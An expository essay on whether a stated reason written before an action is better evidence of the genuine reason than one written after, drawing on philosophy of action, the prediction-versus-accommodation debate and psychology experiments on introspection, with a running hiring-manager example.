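# Explanations written before an action and explanations written after it, as evidence of the real reason

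## What does the test compare, and what counts as a genuine reason?

A *stated reason* is whatever an actor, such as a government, court, employer or private person, says or writes as the reason for an action. People who doubt a stated reason often look at its date. A common rule of thumb is to trust a *prior explanation*, which the actor wrote before acting, more than a *retrospective explanation*, which the actor first wrote afterwards.

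Suppose a manager sends a job applicant a rejection letter on a Wednesday, and the manager's files contain the note "too little experience". If the manager wrote the note on Tuesday, the applicant's experience was on the manager's mind before the letter went out, and the manager did not think of it only in answer to a complaint, because nobody had complained yet. If the manager wrote the note a week after the letter, we can conclude only that the manager could by then offer a lack of experience as a reason. We would expect that if it had been the reason all along, but also if the manager had gone back to the file looking for a presentable reason.

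To find out whether the applicant really lacked experience, we would have to check the CV. Neither note is enough on its own to show whether the lack of experience led to the rejection.

### Three things that go by the name of "reason"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016, revised 2024) distinguishes reasons that favour an action (normative reasons), reasons for which someone acts (motivating reasons), and reasons that merely explain why the action happened (explanatory reasons). Its example is a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity counts in its favour, and may also be why the minister introduces it. But a corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The reduction in obesity still counts in favour of the tax, but it isn't the reason she acted on.

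A motivating reason doesn't have to be true, either. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, so nothing favours the killing, but he still acts on her supposed infidelity. (Some philosophers refuse to call a falsehood a reason and speak of an "apparent reason" instead.) Similarly, suppose the manager misreads the CV, sees two years of work where the applicant listed ten, and says no on that ground. "Too little experience" is then the manager's real reason, even though it is false of the applicant.

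Gascón (2021), in *Why Did You Really Do It?*, takes the same threefold division from the philosopher Maria Alvarez. He counts a cause of someone's action as a motivating reason only if the person recognised it as a reason and let it guide the action. He borrows an example from another philosopher, Jonathan Dancy, in which a teacher gives a student too high a grade under the unconscious influence of the student's neat clothes. The clothes explain the grade, but the teacher never weighed them. Similarly, if an applicant's accent put the manager off without the manager noticing, the accent explains the rejection, but the manager could not have written it down as a reason before or after the decision.

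A *genuine reason* here is a consideration that in fact moved the actor to act, whether or not it was a good one. The hard part of this definition is "moved", and the classic treatment is Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the opening essay of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson analyses a person's reason as a pair: an attitude in favour of actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. But someone can have such a pair and perform the action, he notes, without the pair being why. For example, a man who goes to the gym only to see a friend may exercise there, want to lose weight and think exercise will help. To say that someone acted because of the attitude and the belief, Davidson argues, we have to add that they caused the action. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he treats reasons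 as causes mainly because people have many reasons for what they do and act on only one of them.

Later philosophers have criticized parts of this account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea that motivating reasons are states of mind is now a minority view. Othello, for example, broods on what Desdemona did, not on his own beliefs. This dispute matters little for the manager's note, because the distinction between a reason somebody had and the reason they acted on holds either way. Tuesday's note is decent evidence that the manager *had* a reason, but people who apply the rule of thumb want to know whether the manager acted on it.

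Davidson calls any explanation of an action by the agent's reasons a "rationalization", so for him a rationalization is a true account of why someone acted. Below, the word has its everyday meaning, which is nearly the opposite: a stated reason that the actor constructs, sincerely or not, to fit a choice already made. Gascón quotes the philosopher Robert Audi's definition of this everyday sense, which has three conditions: the person offers reasons for the action, presents the action as rational, at least on its face, given those reasons, and does not thereby explain why he or she did it. For example, a man who just dislikes the taste of peppers says he avoids them for his health. None of the conditions concerns timing, so a person can meet all three in a note written the day before the action.

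Gascón thinks the genuine reason matters less than people suppose if the stated one is good. Because our reports of our own motives are so unreliable, he argues, we should mostly judge a justification by itself, asking whether the facts in it are true and whether the person treats like cases alike. On this approach, we don't need to know when the manager wrote the note. We only need to count the years on the CV and check whether the manager has hired people with fewer.

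That seems right about whether the applicant deserved the rejection, but it is less useful for predicting what the manager will do next. Gascón observes that one would not expect a person who helps others for selfish reasons to help when there is nothing to gain. By the same reasoning, a manager who objects to an accent will probably reject the next applicant who has it, whether or not that applicant has ten years of experience, and will need to record a different explanation if they do. The law also forbids certain motives even when a legitimate reason was available, as the end of this section describes.

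### Five moments, not two

"Before or after" is ambiguous because an explanation can be written before or after any of four moments: the *point of decision*, when the actor actually settles the choice; the action itself; the moment the actor learns the outcome; and the moment someone challenges the actor to explain. The point of decision may come well before the action. Suppose the manager's calendar looks like this.

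| Moment | In the example | What the manager can work into a note from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Point of decision | Monday evening: the manager settles on "no" | The choice itself, to which a reason can now be fitted |
| Action | Wednesday: the letter goes out | The awkwardness of taking it back |
| Learning the outcome | The next Tuesday: the person who got the job starts work, and does well or badly | Hindsight about who was the better candidate |
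| Challenge | The next Wednesday morning: the rejected applicant writes to ask why | The particular accusation that needs an answer |

The manager wrote one note on the first Tuesday, before the letter, the outcome and the complaint, and another on the following Wednesday afternoon, after all three. The manager had already decided against the applicant before writing either note. So the Tuesday note is honestly dated and fully counts as a prior explanation, but it may still be a rationalization, because the manager may have said no on Monday for some other reason and come up with the written explanation on Tuesday.

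If the manager had still been undecided on Tuesday, writing "too little experience" might have affected the decision. The manager might have checked the phrase against the CV, found four years in a closely related job, and invited the applicant to an interview after all. Or the manager might have found the phrase accurate and rejected the applicant because of it. Either way, the consideration would have had a chance to affect the choice, which it did not have in the original example. Someone who finds the note in the file cannot tell which case occurred, because the note and its date are the same in both.

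Even the person who makes a decision can have trouble saying when they made it. Davidson discusses a driver who raises an arm to signal a turn. The driver signals on noticing the turn coming up, which leaves hardly any time to write an explanation first. In other cases, he says, people act intentionally but cannot explain why they acted when they did. Sometimes they can say only that they finally made up their mind, which reports an event but gives no reason. A hiring decision is slower than a hand signal, but it may not have a clear moment either. The manager may have been leaning towards "no" since the first page of the application and noticed only on Monday evening. The date on a document shows at best when it was written, so evidence of when the decision was made has to come from somewhere else, such as an earlier message to a colleague or an order to the printer.

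### Honest mistakes and pretexts

A stated reason can fail to be the genuine one in two ways. Gascón describes a student who says she chose philosophy out of love of knowledge, when she actually chose it for the prestige. She may believe her own account and be mistaken about herself, or she may be insincere. If she is insincere, her account is a *pretext*, a stated reason that its giver knows is not the real one.

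A pretext can rest entirely on true statements about the world. In another of Gascón's examples, a voter picks a candidate because she comes from his home town, and afterwards defends the vote by pointing to her honesty and competence. She is in fact the most honest and competent candidate. If he says these qualities decided his vote, only that claim is false. Similarly, a manager who objects to an applicant's age can write "too little experience", and checking the applicant's record won't expose the pretext if the applicant does have too little experience.

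Timing bears on these two failures differently. The honest but mistaken manager has no wish to deceive anyone. What an early note gives such a person is fresher memory, and no knowledge yet of the outcome to colour it. That helps if the manager once knew the reason and would have lost hold of it in a week. It doesn't help at all if the manager never knew, as with the unnoticed accent, since the error will be there on Tuesday just as it would be a week later. (Psychologists have tested how often people are in that position, and their results are a large part of why Gascón distrusts reports of motive.)

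When the stated reason is a pretext, memory doesn't matter, because the manager knows the real reason on both dates. But the manager learns more over the week. After the complaint arrives, the manager knows the accusation and which facts the applicant can prove, and can choose a reason that fits around them. On the first Tuesday, the manager has to choose without that information, and the note becomes an embarrassment if the firm then gives the job to somebody with even less experience. An early date therefore makes a pretext riskier for its author but does not prevent one. A manager who expects trouble has a strong motive to write the note early, and knowing the rule of thumb adds another.

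Writing an explanation before the action guards against forgetting, hindsight and tailoring the story to an accusation. It protects much less against a bias the actor never noticed or a lie the actor prepared beforehand.

### When several reasons would each have been enough

So far we have assumed that the person in the example acted on one consideration. Often there are several, and then it becomes hard to say what "genuine" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who vacuums early in the morning because there will be no time later and also because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. That person may act on both thoughts, or may have both and act on only one. In Davidson's example, a man poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may himself be wrong about which motive made him do it.

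The obvious way to test whether a consideration caused an action is to imagine the consideration absent and ask whether the action would still have happened. If it would not, the consideration was a cause. This test fails when two considerations were each sufficient. The action would still have happened if either one alone were absent, so by this test neither was a cause, which is absurd.

The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). The accounting firm had put Ann Hopkins's candidacy for partnership on hold, citing her interpersonal skills. The trial judge found that the firm had not invented these complaints as a pretext. He also found that some partners' comments about her came from stereotypes of how women should behave, and that the firm had let those comments influence its decision. So the stated reason was real, and so was another that federal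 law forbade. The firm argued that sex counted as a cause only if the decision would have been different without it. Justice Brennan, writing for a plurality of the justices, replied with a comparison from physics. If two forces move an object, and either alone would have moved it, nobody would conclude that neither caused the motion.

Under Brennan's opinion, the test was therefore whether sex was a factor at the moment of the decision, regardless of later arguments in litigation about what would have happened without it. An employer could still escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Two years later, Congress wrote a "motivating factor" standard into the statute. The opinion also distinguished mixed motives from pretext. In a pretext case, the court asks whether the employer's stated reason was the real one. In a mixed-motive case, the stated reason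 may be true, but the employer has left out another reason that also played a part.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in the same case, proposed a neater rule, under which a motive is a cause if it was sufficient by itself or necessary in combination with others. This rule handles the case of the two forces but does not fully answer Davidson's worry, because a consideration can be strong enough to have produced the action and yet have played no part in it. A test based only on what would have happened cannot easily distinguish such a consideration from a motive that did produce the action.

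It makes sense to allow an action more than one genuine reason, and to count each consideration that moved the actor even if another would have been enough alone. A stated reason can then be genuine and still leave out most of what moved the actor. Davidson remarks that what people later present as *the* reason was often, at the time of acting, "one consideration among many". Suppose that on Monday the manager said no because of thin experience, a high salary demand and a lukewarm reference, and that any one of these would have been enough. The note "Too little experience" would be true whether the manager wrote it on Monday or after the complaint. But a manager writing after the complaint can choose whichever of the three true reasons answers it best.

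## Why would a reason written first be better evidence?

A manager who already knows that an applicant was rejected can search the file for anything that supports the decision. If the file holds ten details, and each has a 15% chance of looking like a drawback, the chance that at least one does is about 80%. The manager can therefore easily find a reason that fits the rejection, whether or not it is the real one, so finding one is only weak evidence of why the applicant was rejected.

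The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the manager's note gives the real reason, and the evidence is that this reason fits what the manager did. A reader multiplies their earlier odds for the claim by the ratio to get their new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

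### The manager's note in figures

Nobody has measured these probabilities for hiring notes, so the figures below are only illustrative. Suppose the reader starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the stated reason is genuine. If it is genuine, it will very probably fit the rejection, whenever the manager wrote it. We can use 90% for that probability, to allow for people who explain their reasons badly.

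If the stated reason is not genuine, the chance that it fits the decision depends heavily on whether the manager had already decided when writing it. A manager who had decided could search for a reason that fit, which gives the 0.8 above. A manager who was still undecided did not know what decision the reason would have to fit, so it would fit only by luck, say with a probability of 0.3. For example, the manager might write "strong references" and then turn the applicant down because of an accent, leaving a note that supports the opposite decision.

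| When the manager wrote the note | Chance of a fit if the reason is genuine | Chance of a fit if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the decision | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | about 53% |
| Before the decision | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% |
| Before the letter, with an even chance that the decision came first | 0.9 | 0.55 | about 1.64 | about 62% |

The bottom row usually applies to someone who finds Tuesday's note in the file, because the note's date does not show whether the decision came first. The 0.55 is the average of 0.8 and 0.3, which assumes that managers who write down their genuine reasons are as likely to have decided early as managers who don't. This may overstate the note's value as evidence, because a manager who has already decided privately and needs something for the file is especially likely to write an early note that isn't genuine.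 In that case the ratio is lower than 1.64.

If *q* is the chance that the decision came before the note, the ratio is 0.9 / (0.3 + 0.5*q*). At *q* = 0.9 it is 1.2, and the probability is about 55%. At *q* = 1 it is 1.125, the same as for a note written the week after. So if the manager settled on "no" on Monday evening and wrote the note on Tuesday, writing it before the letter went out doesn't make it better evidence in this respect.

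The starting odds matter too. A sceptic who gives the stated reason only a 20% chance of being genuine should raise that to about 43% for a note written before the decision, and to about 22% for one written after.

### Reasons that rule something out

The ratio also depends on what the manager wrote. "We want the right person for the team" fits hiring the applicant as well as it fits rejecting them, so a manager could write it at any time, for any motive, without contradicting the outcome. Karl Popper made this complaint about psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he thought their followers could adjust them to explain any event, whereas relativity theory made specific predictions that could have failed.

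"Nobody with less than five years in payroll" is riskier to write, because hiring anyone with less experience would contradict it. Suppose the manager writes it before opening the applications and then makes three decisions that it covers. If each decision has a 0.9 chance of fitting the rule when the rule is genuine and a 0.3 chance when it plays no part, the chances of three fits are 0.729 and 0.027. Three fits are therefore 27 times as likely if the rule is genuine, which raises a 50% probability that it is genuine to 96%. This calculation assumes that the three decisions are independent, which they probably aren't. If applicants with the accent that the manager dislikes also tend to have less payroll experience, the rule will keep fitting decisions that it did not cause.

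A rule can pass a hard test even if its author states it after the fact. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe to the extent that a false hypothesis would probably fail it. In her example, someone adds up a class's exam scores and announces the average. The claim comes entirely from the data, but it could hardly fit the data if it were false. Similarly, if the manager first mentions the five-year rule after the complaint, an investigator can check forty earlier applications to see whether the manager followed it.

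The manager, however, may have gone through the same forty files before explaining the decisions, looking for a rule that fit them. Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance. A reader of the late explanation would want to know how many other rules the manager tried and dropped, but the explanation is unlikely to include them.

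### Fitting a theory to known facts

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about theories since the nineteenth century. In a *prediction*, a scientist has the theory first and then finds that the data agree with it, whereas in an *accommodation* the scientist builds the theory to fit data already known. William Whewell thought successful predictions deserved special credit. John Stuart Mill thought they mainly impressed the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary".

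The best-known defence of prediction is a thought experiment in Maher's (1988) *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. One subject watches 99 coin tosses, reports the results, and then predicts heads for the next toss. Another writes down 100 results in advance, also with heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. People whom Maher asked put the chance of heads on the last toss at about one half in the first case and near certainty in the second. Guessing 99 tosses by luck is so unlikely that the second subject almost certainly has a reliable method, while the first has shown no sign of one.

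Maher thinks the reception of Mendeleev's periodic table followed the same pattern. In 1871 Mendeleev arranged 62 known elements and described three that nobody had found. After chemists discovered two of them, they became much more confident about the third, though the number of elements supporting the table had risen only from 62 to 64. Some historians dispute that chemists were so impressed by the predictions coming before the discoveries.

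For Maher, then, timing matters because it is a sign of a reliable method. He points out that timing adds nothing if we already know that the method is perfect or that it is pure guesswork, and that it can even mislead. Suppose the experimenter has secretly tossed the coin beforehand and asks for predictions only when the last toss was tails. A run of correct predictions is then evidence against heads on the last toss.

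Roger White gave a similar account in 2003. A theory's fit with some data is some evidence that the theorist is good at finding the truth, but only if the theorist didn't design the theory to fit those data. White goes further than Maher in thinking that this advantage would remain even for an observer who knew everything the scientific community knew, since nobody can see directly how reliable their methods are.

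In the manager's case, the "method" is whatever produces the manager's reports of motive. A manager who writes down a deciding criterion before each of twenty decisions, and whose decisions all fit those criteria, has a record somewhat like that of the subject who predicted the coin. But the manager makes the decisions being predicted, while the subject had no control over the coin. Correct predictions also show only that the manager knew what the decisions would be. Someone who always rejects people with a certain accent can predict those rejections perfectly and still give the wrong reason for them.

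### A sign of something else, or valuable in itself?

Maher's position is a form of *weak predictivism*, the view that prediction matters as a sign of some other good feature. *Strong predictivism* holds that prediction is better in itself. Most philosophers who see an advantage in prediction take the weak view and disagree mainly about what the other feature is.

Peter Lipton, in a 1998 essay for the Cambridge HPS Department, attributes the advantage to the absence of fudging. Scientists who have awkward data to fit may add a complication to the theory, perhaps without noticing. Scientists who don't yet know the data have no motive to do this and wouldn't know which complication to add. Lipton compares this to a double-blind drug trial, in which the doctor's judgement is more reliable because the doctor doesn't know who got the drug. A manager who is still undecided on Monday morning is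 "blind" in the same sense, with no verdict to protect and so no reason to describe a respectable CV as "too little experience".

Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that because data contain errors, a theory that fits the data too closely has probably captured the errors as well. They imagine two scientists with the same data: Penny builds her theory on part of it and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. Penny's success is a reason to prefer her theory if we can't see the theories or how the scientists made them. If we can see both theories, it doesn't matter who predicted what, because we can score each theory on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for every adjustable part.

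If a simple rule such as "under five years" accounts for forty decisions, it matters little whether the manager wrote it before or after them. But a manager can make a rule fit any forty decisions by adding enough exceptions, as in "under five years, unless they trained locally, except in the spring." The date matters most when a reader has only one decision and one short note, and can't see what the manager tried before writing it.

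Keynes argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has some independent ground, and that this ground gives it the extra support, so a lucky guess gains nothing by coming first. Similarly, a manager who writes "experience" before deciding will usually have some ground for caring about it, such as that the job involves working alone. A reader who already knows that about the job learns less from knowing that the manager wrote the reason first. John Worrall also denies that time order matters in itself. He thinks it matters whether the theorist *needed* the data to arrive at the theory, and he argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014) that Maher's account, properly stated, comes down to this view.

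Eric Barnes thinks the important thing is the basis on which a scientist publicly *endorses* a theory, however the scientist first came up with it, so in his view the others look at the wrong event. It would not matter if the manager thought of "too little experience" in a flash of irritation, only whether the manager then stood by it without relying on the verdict. Barnes also treats prediction as a matter of degree, which suits notes, since "Perhaps a bit junior?" commits the manager to much less than "I will not appoint anyone this junior".

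On the other side, Dellsén (2025) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that scientists who have announced a hypothesis have a motive to make the data agree with it, and may do so without realising. After the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation in 1903, more than forty scientists claimed to have seen its effects, but the radiation did not exist. Scientists who choose their hypothesis after seeing the data have no such motive, because they can change the hypothesis instead. Dellsén accepts that prediction may also have advantages.

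A manager who has put "too little experience" on file might also undercount the years on the CV by leaving out part-time work. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the manager skewed the record, in which case the reader would return to even odds. The 75% in the table then falls to 70% (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50%). This reduction is modest, but it would be larger for a manager who controls all the records.

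Some of this debate applies to reasons for action only with a change. Lipton describes a boy who shoots an arrow into a barn and then paints a bullseye around it. A theorist who fits a theory to known data also avoids the risk of missing, but Lipton argues that the theory doesn't, because different data would have refuted it whenever it was built. This is a good argument about theories, since the truth of a theory of light doesn't depend on how anyone came to believe it. But a stated reason is a claim about its author, so how the author came to write it is close to what we want to know. If the manager made up the reason afterwards to fit the decision, that is a real ground for doubt.

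### *The Bottom Line*

*The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the case against reasons written after a conclusion. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp suggest which one, but they are unreliable. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with only the signs that favour B. A curious inquirer lists all the signs for both boxes before writing at the bottom that B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond.

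The two sheets look much the same when read from the top, but the inquirer's bottom line would have changed if the signs had been different, while only different bids would have changed the arguer's. Once the arguer has written that line, adding reasons above it cannot make it a better guide to where the diamond is. Yudkowsky applies this to a driver whose brakes squeal and who looks for reasons not to repair them. The driver actually reached that conclusion by following the rule "Never repair anything expensive", so the driver's safety depends on whether that rule is a good one.

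This is close to the idea that a genuine reason is whatever produced the decision. If the manager decided on "no" on Monday evening because of an accent, Tuesday's note could not have influenced that decision, even if everything in it is true.

The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, objects that a convincing case is usually harder to make for a falsehood than for a truth, so a convincing case from a clever arguer is still some evidence. That seems right, and the ratio of 1.125 in the table expresses it. It is also compatible with Yudkowsky's claim about the bottom line itself, because a reader can learn from the lines above it. For example, a blue stamp is still a sign of a diamond, no matter who points it out. A weak case can also be informative. If a manager facing a lawsuit has a week to search the file and finds only one spelling mistake, a reader should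 become *less* confident that there was a respectable reason.

A conclusion can also come first without being fixed. *Against the Bottom Line*, a discussion of the essay, distinguishes a candidate conclusion from a decision already made. Darwin thought of natural selection before he had strong evidence for it, then spent years collecting the evidence. The manager could pencil "no?" on the application on Monday morning, and reading the CV properly afterward could still change the answer.

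Yudkowsky warns readers not to use his argument against every conclusion they dislike, because a clever arguer can still be right. If a clever arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

### What a late note can have caused

A simpler argument for the rule of thumb is that causes come before their effects. The manager wrote the second note a week after posting the letter, so the second note cannot have led to the letter.

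A note written after a decision cannot have caused that decision, but the thought recorded in the note may have come earlier and caused it. A manager may have noticed an applicant's thin CV on Monday, rejected the applicant because of it, and written nothing down for nine days. The late note would then correctly report the real reason. Similarly, a driver who swerves to avoid a child can explain the swerve only afterwards, and hardly anyone would doubt the explanation because it came late.

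A stated reason can be ruled out if it depends on something the actor didn't know when they acted. Suppose a manager writes that a poor reference decided the matter, but the reference arrived after the decision letter went out. The reference cannot have been the real reason, even if the manager now sincerely believes it was. To show this, an investigator needs to know when the manager learned of the reference, regardless of when the manager wrote the explanation.

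Because an early note comes before the choice, writing it could have affected the choice, as it could for a manager who was still undecided on Tuesday. But the same thought may equally have led to both the note and the rejection, without the writing making any difference. Or the manager may have decided to reject the candidate because of their accent, and that decision then led to both the note and the letter. In that case, the note would predict the letter perfectly without giving the real reason for it. To tell these possibilities apart, we would need to know what the manager would have done if the CV had listed ten years of experience.

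## Do people know afterwards why they acted?

Nobody can rerun the manager's decision with a different CV, but psychologists can give similar groups of people the same task with one detail changed. If the groups behave differently, the detail made the difference, and the psychologists can see whether anyone mentions it when explaining what they did. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many experiments of this kind and added several more. They concluded that when people explain an action, they usually judge what would plausibly cause such an action, much as an outsider would, rather than consult a memory of how they decided.

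### Stockings, detergents and two cords

In the most famous of these experiments, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When interviewers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. (The experimenters had not planned to study position. They were trying to find out whether the smell of the garments made a difference, and it didn't.)

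This shows that position influenced the group's choices, but not which shoppers it influenced. About a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the pair on the right even if position had no effect, and nobody can tell those shoppers from the ones who picked it because of its position.

The same problem is easier to see in another experiment, in which 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, seeing the cue doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, here "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said things like "My mother uses Tide". About half the students who gave the expected answer after seeing a cue would have given it anyway, and for them a reason like the mother's detergent may well be the right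 one. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their subjects may often have been correct in saying that something else mattered more.

An experiment Norman Maier published in 1931 gives clearer evidence about individuals. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and Maier asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help people solve the problem. Everyone in this group credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

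The most important result for the rule of thumb about timing is that people made the same mistake about a passage's effect before reading it as after. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students whose copies lacked it predicted almost exactly the same effect. If people draw both answers from a general belief about what moves readers, asking them earlier will not correct the mistake.

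### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In the stocking experiment, nobody can prove that a particular shopper's explanation was false. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed people photographs of two faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On some trials they secretly handed over the other photograph. People noticed only about 13% of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained with apparent ease why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

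He chose a woman without earrings, so his liking for earrings cannot have been the reason, and we know his explanation was wrong. This effect is called *choice blindness*. The researchers also compared explanations of swapped choices with explanations of real ones, and found no difference in how emotional, specific or detailed they were. A reader who trusts the manager's note because it sounds confident and detailed is relying on features that the false explanations had too. In the previous section's terms, the likelihood ratio for those features was about 1.

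The explanations people gave for their real choices may still have been true, even if they looked like the invented ones. The trick also gave people false evidence about what they had chosen, by handing them a photograph they hadn't picked, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. Later research that measured the size of people's pupils suggests that they may detect more than they report, and are less blind to the swaps than the first experiments suggested.

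Split-brain patients are a more extreme case. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of their brains to treat severe epilepsy. In most people the left half controls speech. Each half receives information from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of one patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. When they asked him to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

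The left hemisphere of his brain, which was speaking, had never seen the snow, so it could not have known the origin of the right hemisphere's choice. Chater's *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, an essay for a general audience, argues that if explanations are only fluent inventions, the left hemisphere should be able to explain the choice anyway, and it can. But we would expect the same result if people invented explanations only when they had no access to the true cause and otherwise reported it correctly, so the test does little to separate the two views. It does establish that a person can give a wrong explanation sincerely, immediately, and without any feeling of guessing.

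None of these experiments tells us how often people's explanations are false in ordinary life. Split-brain patients are very rare, and experimenters don't normally swap the things we choose. Nisbett and Wilson say openly that they picked their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. (They add that their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports, since most of the things they expected to have an influence had none.)

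### What the shoppers may have got right

The philosopher Constantine Sandis thinks psychologists have misread the stocking experiment. Sandis's (2015) *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* gives the example of Professor Moody, who believes he grades essays purely on merit, although his moods affect what he sees in them. In a bad mood he finds a reference pedestrian that he might have found imaginative on another day. For Sandis, the mood explains the low grade but isn't Moody's reason for it, like the neat clothes that swayed Dancy's teacher. Moody marked the essay down because it struck him as pedestrian, and he can report that correctly, but he doesn't know why it struck him that way.

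A shopper may have chosen the last pair of stockings because it seemed smoother. It wasn't smoother, but people can act on false beliefs, as Othello did. Its position would then explain why it seemed smoother, and the shopper would have reported the reason accurately. Sandis also discusses a marketing test in which housewives tried identical detergent from three differently coloured boxes for a few weeks. They reported that the detergent from the yellow box was too strong, and some said it had ruined their clothes. If a woman then refused to buy it, she would have been acting on what she thought it did to her laundry, even if she thought so only because of the box's colour.

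Sandis's argument is convincing for the detergent, because the women had weeks to form a belief before giving a verdict. It is less certain for the stockings. A shopper may have felt that the last pair was smoother and chosen it for that reason, or may have chosen the last pair and thought of smoothness only when the interviewer asked. Smoothness is a genuine reason only in the first case, and the experiment doesn't show which happened. The argument also doesn't work for the man who praised the earrings, because he was explaining a choice that he hadn't made.

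Shoppers who never considered position didn't misreport their reasons by leaving it out. But position would still predict the next shopper's choice of pair better than smoothness would.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking case, similarly distinguishes the process of deciding from its causes. On this view, people may be able to observe themselves deciding but not what started the process. The article also objects to treating an answer given afterwards as a test of introspection, since the answer may come from memory or reasoning instead.

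Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, also criticized the experiments. They called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that the data did not support their conclusions once *demand characteristics*, the cues from which people work out what an experimenter expects of them, were taken into account. A shopper who is asked whether the position of some stockings affected her judgement may say no because yes would sound foolish, a possibility Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged. Adair and Spinner further objected to the comparison with outsiders. When an outsider and the person who acted give the same explanation, both may be relying on the same general knowledge, but the person who acted may also have remembered the reason.

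Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are sometimes right about their reasons. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant had superb academic credentials, whether she was physically attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. As the experimenters expected, the women reported accurately what had affected their judgement of her intelligence, but much less accurately what had made them like her. Nisbett and Bellows had expected accurate reports about intelligence because everyone in a culture learns what counts as a sign of it. Critics who reanalysed the data in 1978 argued that it showed real access to mental processes. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, the manager would probably be right in saying that a thin CV made the applicant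 seem unqualified, but only because a thin CV usually has that effect.

### When people report their reasons accurately

Recent experiments have tested whether people know more about their reasons than an outsider could guess. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards people rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers worked out from the choices how much weight each person had given each attribute, and compared those weights with the ratings.

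They measured the agreement with a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. In two studies of homes, the averages were 0.80 and 0.86. In a third study, where people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked, the average was 0.57. Before seeing these results, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher figure.

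Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute and most of them only had to name it. Excluding these people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had given equal weight to every attribute they cared about. Between 35% and 47% described the whole method correctly, compared with the roughly 17% expected from guessing.

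Morris and colleagues tested whether general knowledge could explain these results by showing each person's choices to somebody else, who was paid for guessing the weights correctly. These observers did fairly well, but their average correlations were 0.17 lower than the choosers' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So the choosers seem to have had information beyond the choices themselves. It could have come from introspection, although the researchers admit that people might instead have relied on what they already knew about their own tastes.

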